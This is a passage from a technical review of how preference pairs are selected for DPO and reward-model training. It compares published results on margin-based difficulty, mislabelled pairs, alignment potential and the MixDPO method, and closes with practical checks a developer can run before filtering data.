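| 1 below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| 2 below | 49.1% | 50.7% |
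| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |

The chosen response stays the same down each column, so its quality can't explain the differences. When the best response was chosen, moving the rejected response from near the top to the mean added 20 points. The gap therefore has a large effect of its own here, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

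Choosing a rejected response that scored below the mean added little, and choosing the very worst one made results worse. The width of the gap doesn't explain the drop. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 400 responses is about 3 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about 3 below. Two of the pair types in the table therefore have gaps of about 5 deviations, but one gave 49.1% and the other, which includes the worst response, gave 39.4%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to outliers. The worst of 400 responses may also be flawed in a way that the model almost never repeats.

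None of the 84 models did worse than its starting point on the length-corrected score. Even training on pairs of two excellent responses improved Llama slightly, from 23.8% to 28.4%. In this setting, choosing close pairs missed most of the possible gain but did no harm, whereas training on pairs of refusals made two chat models less safe.

These results count against the common practice of sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst, which gave 45.2% with 5 responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Xiao and colleagues instead recommend using the best response in the whole sample as the chosen one and the worst of 5 random responses as the rejected one. They describe the worst of 5 as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. It averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests this is nearly as good.

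The best result with 400 responses was only 5.5 points above ordinary best-against-worst pairing with 5 responses, though it required 80 times as much generation.

### Two opposite rules based on one measure

Gao and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by when a model learns it. They first recorded the training step after which a model reliably separated the two responses in each of 300 held-out pairs. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the pairs in much the same order, whichever part of the data they trained on. Tracking this for a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used loss on held-out data instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, measured its loss on the other half, and averaged the results over three such splits. Rankings by this loss correlated with rankings by learning step at about 0.93.

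Selective DPO trains on the pairs with the lowest loss, from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, it keeps half of the data. Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 27.1% with Selective DPO, compared with 15.1% with ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B's was 24.9%, compared with 18.2%.

Because the DPO loss depends only on the implicit margin, ranking by loss is the same as ranking by implicit margin with its sign, apart from the averaging. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* ranks pairs by that same quantity and keeps the ones that Gao and colleagues throw away. It compared the two rules on four datasets, using a tenth of each to train Tülu 3 8B:

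| Dataset | Lowest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO's 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth every time, but only by about 1 point. The model had scored 2.6% before training, so a random tenth already produced nearly all of the gain, and any selection rule could add little more.

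The reward models from the same paper show more clearly what hard pairs teach. On RewardBench, training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by 1 to 4 points, although it fell short of the full dataset in three cases out of four. With the Skywork data, the hardest tenth raised accuracy on deliberately tricky chat pairs to 77.9%, compared with 68.9% for the full dataset. On reasoning it reached only 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full dataset and 63.4% for a random tenth. (The selected responses were also about 7% longer than average. Training on the longest tenth gave about a quarter of the overall gain over random selection.)

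With SHP, accuracy fell from 70.6% when training on the hardest 10% of pairs to 62.8% when training on the hardest 5%. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because 5% of SHP is still about 19,000 pairs. The hardest pairs have the most negative margins, which means the selecting model most strongly preferred the response labelled worse.

Deng and colleagues separated the pairs near zero from those with strongly negative margins. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule, and GPT-4 judged the results:

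| Pairs selected | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| External margin: most positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margin: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| External margin: most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
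| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both combined: most positive | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with strongly negative margins did far worse. A rule that picks pairs in order from the lowest signed margin therefore selects the harmful, strongly negative pairs before the unhelpful ones near zero. Wide margins weren't reliably better, since on summaries the pairs with the most positive implicit margins also did worse than random pairs.

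The hardest tenth may still have helped in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* because of the model that computed the margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* used a released chat model that had learned its preferences from other data. A low margin may mean only that the labels reflect a preference that model hadn't learned, which a new model could learn easily. Gao and colleagues, like Deng and colleagues, computed margins with models trained on part of the same dataset. If such a model still can't predict a label, the label may be wrong or depend on something the model can't detect. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has changed only the training data of the model that computes the margins.

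### Where the external and implicit margins disagree

The mislabelled pair from Huang and colleagues in the first section has an external margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5. It is therefore among the easiest pairs by external margin, among the hardest by signed implicit margin, and easy by absolute implicit margin.

The following table compares it with three invented pairs. In the pencil pair, the reward model detects the wrong digit, but the language model doesn't yet distinguish 408 from 418. The library answers are tied, and the last pair consists of a correct sum and a refusal to answer. The numbers under each rule show the order in which that rule would choose the pairs.

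| | Wrong label | 408 over 418 | Library answers | Sum over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External margin | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Implicit margin | −5.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Widest external margin | 1st | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Lowest implicit margin | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Lowest loss | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Alignment potential | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 2nd |

The first two rules rank the mislabeled pair first, although that pair would count as easy by one paper's definition and hard by another's. Choosing by lowest loss avoids the mislabeled pair but favors one the model has already learned. Only the last rule ranks the pencil pair first.

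Alignment potential is the score that Huang and colleagues propose:

alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

The score is high when the gap between the two responses is large under the reward model and close to zero under the language model. For the mislabelled pair it is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Without the absolute values, it would have been 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, among the highest. GPT-4's judgments matched the labels more often in the top tenth of pairs chosen with absolute values than in the top tenth chosen without them.

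Because the score uses absolute values, it would still be 0.7 if the label had been right and the model confidently wrong, and the developer would lose a valuable correction. The paper's theorem doesn't show whether taking absolute values is a good choice, because it supports a different score. It proves that always training on the pair with the largest difference between its true and implicit margins takes fewer than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. That score would rank a confidently misjudged pair near the top. This is safe in the theorem because it assumes exact rewards, so the model is always wrong when it contradicts them.

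Huang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring 40% of self-generated pairs for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Compared with a random 40%, these pairs raised length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other, and Arena-Hard win rates by 4.7 and 7.1. Selecting by the score also beat selecting by either margin alone. An untrained model has a DPO margin of zero on every pair, so the researchers used SimPO's implicit reward, which is higher for the response that is already more probable under the model.

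Huang and colleagues also used the score in self-play, where the model writes new prompts as well as responses. An earlier method, eva, picks the prompts whose best and worst responses are furthest apart and has the model rewrite them into new ones. Huang and colleagues instead had the prompts rewritten first, then kept the 10,000 new pairs with the highest alignment potential. With DPO, adding these to 10,000 ordinary pairs raised Llama's win rate from 29.8% to 42.8%, but adding 10,000 more ordinary pairs instead raised it to 42.7%. The selected pairs had a clear advantage only for Llama with SimPO, where the win rate was 43.8%, compared with 35.8% for the additional ordinary pairs. For Gemma, the selected pairs led by 1.3 points with DPO and 0.4 with SimPO.

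Deng and colleagues look for pairs that are clear by both margins. They train a small model on 2,000 random pairs to get implicit margins, rescale each margin to a probability that the label is right, and combine the two:

combined = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99. If the second probability is 0.5 instead, the result stays at 0.9, and if it is 0.2, the result falls to 0.69. The formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. The weak correlation between their margins makes this more plausible but doesn't prove it.

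Training on a tenth of the data, chosen this way, gave higher AlpacaEval scores than training on the full dataset in all four settings for Llama 3 8B, by 1.4 to 4.1 points after length correction. In three rounds of training on self-generated data, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs per round raised the final score of the Instruct version from 44.5% to 48.5%.

In one comparison in the same paper, Deng and colleagues selected pairs in which the prompt made both responses easier to predict by about the same amount. Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained on its own responses, scored 35.0% with this method, compared with 31.5% for random selection and 35.1% for the widest external margins. The base version, trained on the same pairs, which it hadn't written, scored 11.1%, slightly below random selection. When two responses are close on this measure, one can still be much better than the other, so the result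 doesn't support choosing pairs of nearly equal quality.

### Imitating the chosen response in a close pair

Pang and colleagues agree that DPO learns little from close pairs, but argue that these pairs still contain good text. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, ordered from the widest rating gap to the narrowest. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs and ignores the rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are equally good, the labeller's choice between them no longer matters, because either is worth imitating.

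For Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 9.4% to 14.4%. The uncorrected rate rose more, from 16.8% to 36.7%, which suggests that MixDPO's answers were much longer. On Arena-Hard the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, so the improvement wasn't consistent across benchmarks.

The ablations suggest that both parts of the method help. Ordering the pairs improved on random order, and finishing with SFT on the closest pairs gave a better length-corrected score than either discarding them or continuing with DPO. The amount of SFT is critical, however:

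| Pairs moved from DPO to SFT | Length-corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| About 7,400 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| About 18,700 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| About 30,700 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 3.7% and 10.2%, so moving half of the data to SFT erased the benefit of DPO. SFT on every chosen response in the dataset led to even lower scores, 0.3% and 1.7%. These responses seem unlikely to be a rich source of information if imitating more of them lowers the scores so much. A short final round of SFT may help mainly by shortening the answers.

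One test does suggest that the choice of pairs matters. When the researchers swapped the two groups, so that DPO trained on the closest tenth of pairs and SFT on the next-closest tenth, the length-corrected score dropped to 8.7%. But the two groups are similar, so such a large drop could also reflect variation between training runs. The paper doesn't measure that variation, and its standard errors cover only the benchmark.

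MixDPO's results also depend on how it measures the gap. Using a reward model's margin instead of the original ratings gave 7.1%, and using the distance between embeddings gave 8.8%, both below ordinary DPO. Those runs used a learning rate ten times lower, which puts them at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Gao and colleagues found that the order of the pairs matters much less than which pairs the developer includes. Training on the easy half in random order worked about as well as training on it from easiest to hardest. Mixing random pairs into every batch of an ordered run didn't prevent the decline once training reached the hard pairs.

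### Testing the explanations for the conflict

Much of the conflict arises because papers define difficulty differently. Two papers can both recommend "hard" pairs but select mostly different data, or give opposite advice but pick the same mislabelled pair. Text similarity adds to the confusion. Pang and colleagues found that UltraFeedback pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have more similar embeddings, so removing near-identical responses would tend to remove clear preferences.

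Wrong labels explain the damage from strongly negative margins, but not the whole disadvantage of close pairs, which also did worse under Wibisono and colleagues' oracle. Gao and colleagues go further and argue that difficult pairs aren't mainly mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help. That test can rule out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 35% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 65% wrong, and if the pairs were ties, reversing their labels would change nothing.

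The loss function seems less important. Pairs with wide gaps gave better results in reward model training and GRPO as well as DPO, and Deng and colleagues' selected pairs also beat the full dataset with three other preference losses. Likelihood displacement doesn't look like the main problem with close pairs in general chat. When Pang and colleagues tried remedies for it on UltraFeedback, every one scored below ordinary DPO's 9.4%. DPOP reached 4.5%, DPO with an added SFT term reached 4.3%, and removing the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores gave 8.1%. The researchers may not have tuned these methods fully, but the result fits Razin and colleagues' suspicion that displacement is often benign in this setting.

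Gao and colleagues attribute their results to hard pairs exceeding a model's capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a 7,000-pair dataset, adding the hardest pairs last. The 3B model did best with 64% of the pairs, and the 14B model with 81%. Deng and colleagues found that selecting pairs improved on the full dataset by 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.2 points for the 14B version. Wibisono and colleagues also found that easy pairs helped smaller models most. These results suggest that model size matters, though larger models might just tolerate bad labels better. Size can't explain why two papers gave opposite advice for models of about 8 billion parameters.

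In Deng and colleagues' table, training on 2,000 random pairs gave better results than training on the full dataset, both for summaries and for UltraFeedback. Part of the apparent benefit of selecting good pairs therefore came from training on fewer pairs, and a comparison with the full dataset alone overstates the effect of the selection rule. The number of pairs doesn't explain the main contradiction, since Deng and colleagues and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* both tested a tenth of UltraFeedback.

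Benchmarks can change the ranking of methods by themselves. Gao and colleagues followed AlpacaEval's standard procedure, whereas Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Both tested Llama 3 8B after training on UltraFeedback, though not always the same copies of the models:

| Method | Gao: length-corrected | Gao: uncorrected | Pang: length-corrected | Pang: uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
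| DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 14.0% |
| Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

Selective DPO beat DPO by a wide margin in both evaluations, but after correction for response length it led by 6.7 points in one and trailed slightly in the other. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Because evaluations can differ this much, a 1-point advantage for hard pairs in one paper is weak evidence. Reward model tests avoid the problem of long answers, but in those tests hard pairs helped with tricky chat and hurt reasoning, so their value depends on which skill the developer wants.

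When Pang and colleagues ran Selective DPO on pairs of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses, it scored 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. They didn't explain the low score. The rule was tuned on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from several models, and may need different settings for self-generated pairs.

### What a developer can measure before filtering

A developer can first find out why the close pairs in a dataset are close by having a second judge compare about 200 pairs with the smallest external margins, each in both orders. If the judge often changes its verdict with the order, or agrees with the labels about half the time, the labels carry little information. If it agrees with them 80% of the time, the reward model is probably underestimating real differences, and dropping the pairs would waste good labels. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for the agreement rate is about 7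 points at most.

Implicit margins take little compute to add if a small model can supply them, as in Deng and colleagues' method. Selective DPO's ranking takes much more, because it trains six models on half of the data each, which is equivalent to three ordinary runs. Either way, the pairs worth reading by hand are those with a wide external margin and a strongly negative implicit one. They include both the worst labels and the mistakes that the model most needs to correct. No formula based on the two margins can tell these apart, although a calculator can if the pairs are about arithmetic.

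A trial run should train one model on the selected pairs and another on a random sample of the same number of pairs, for the same number of steps. The developer should also check how much longer the chosen responses are than the rejected ones in each set. Both models should then be tested with two judges and on some tasks with checkable answers.

If the model generated the responses itself, the developer can sample again instead of dropping the prompt. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that replacing a strong rejected response with an average one recovers most of the lost benefit. This works only if the model's responses to the prompt still vary in quality, which the developer can usually tell from the spread of scores across the first five samples.
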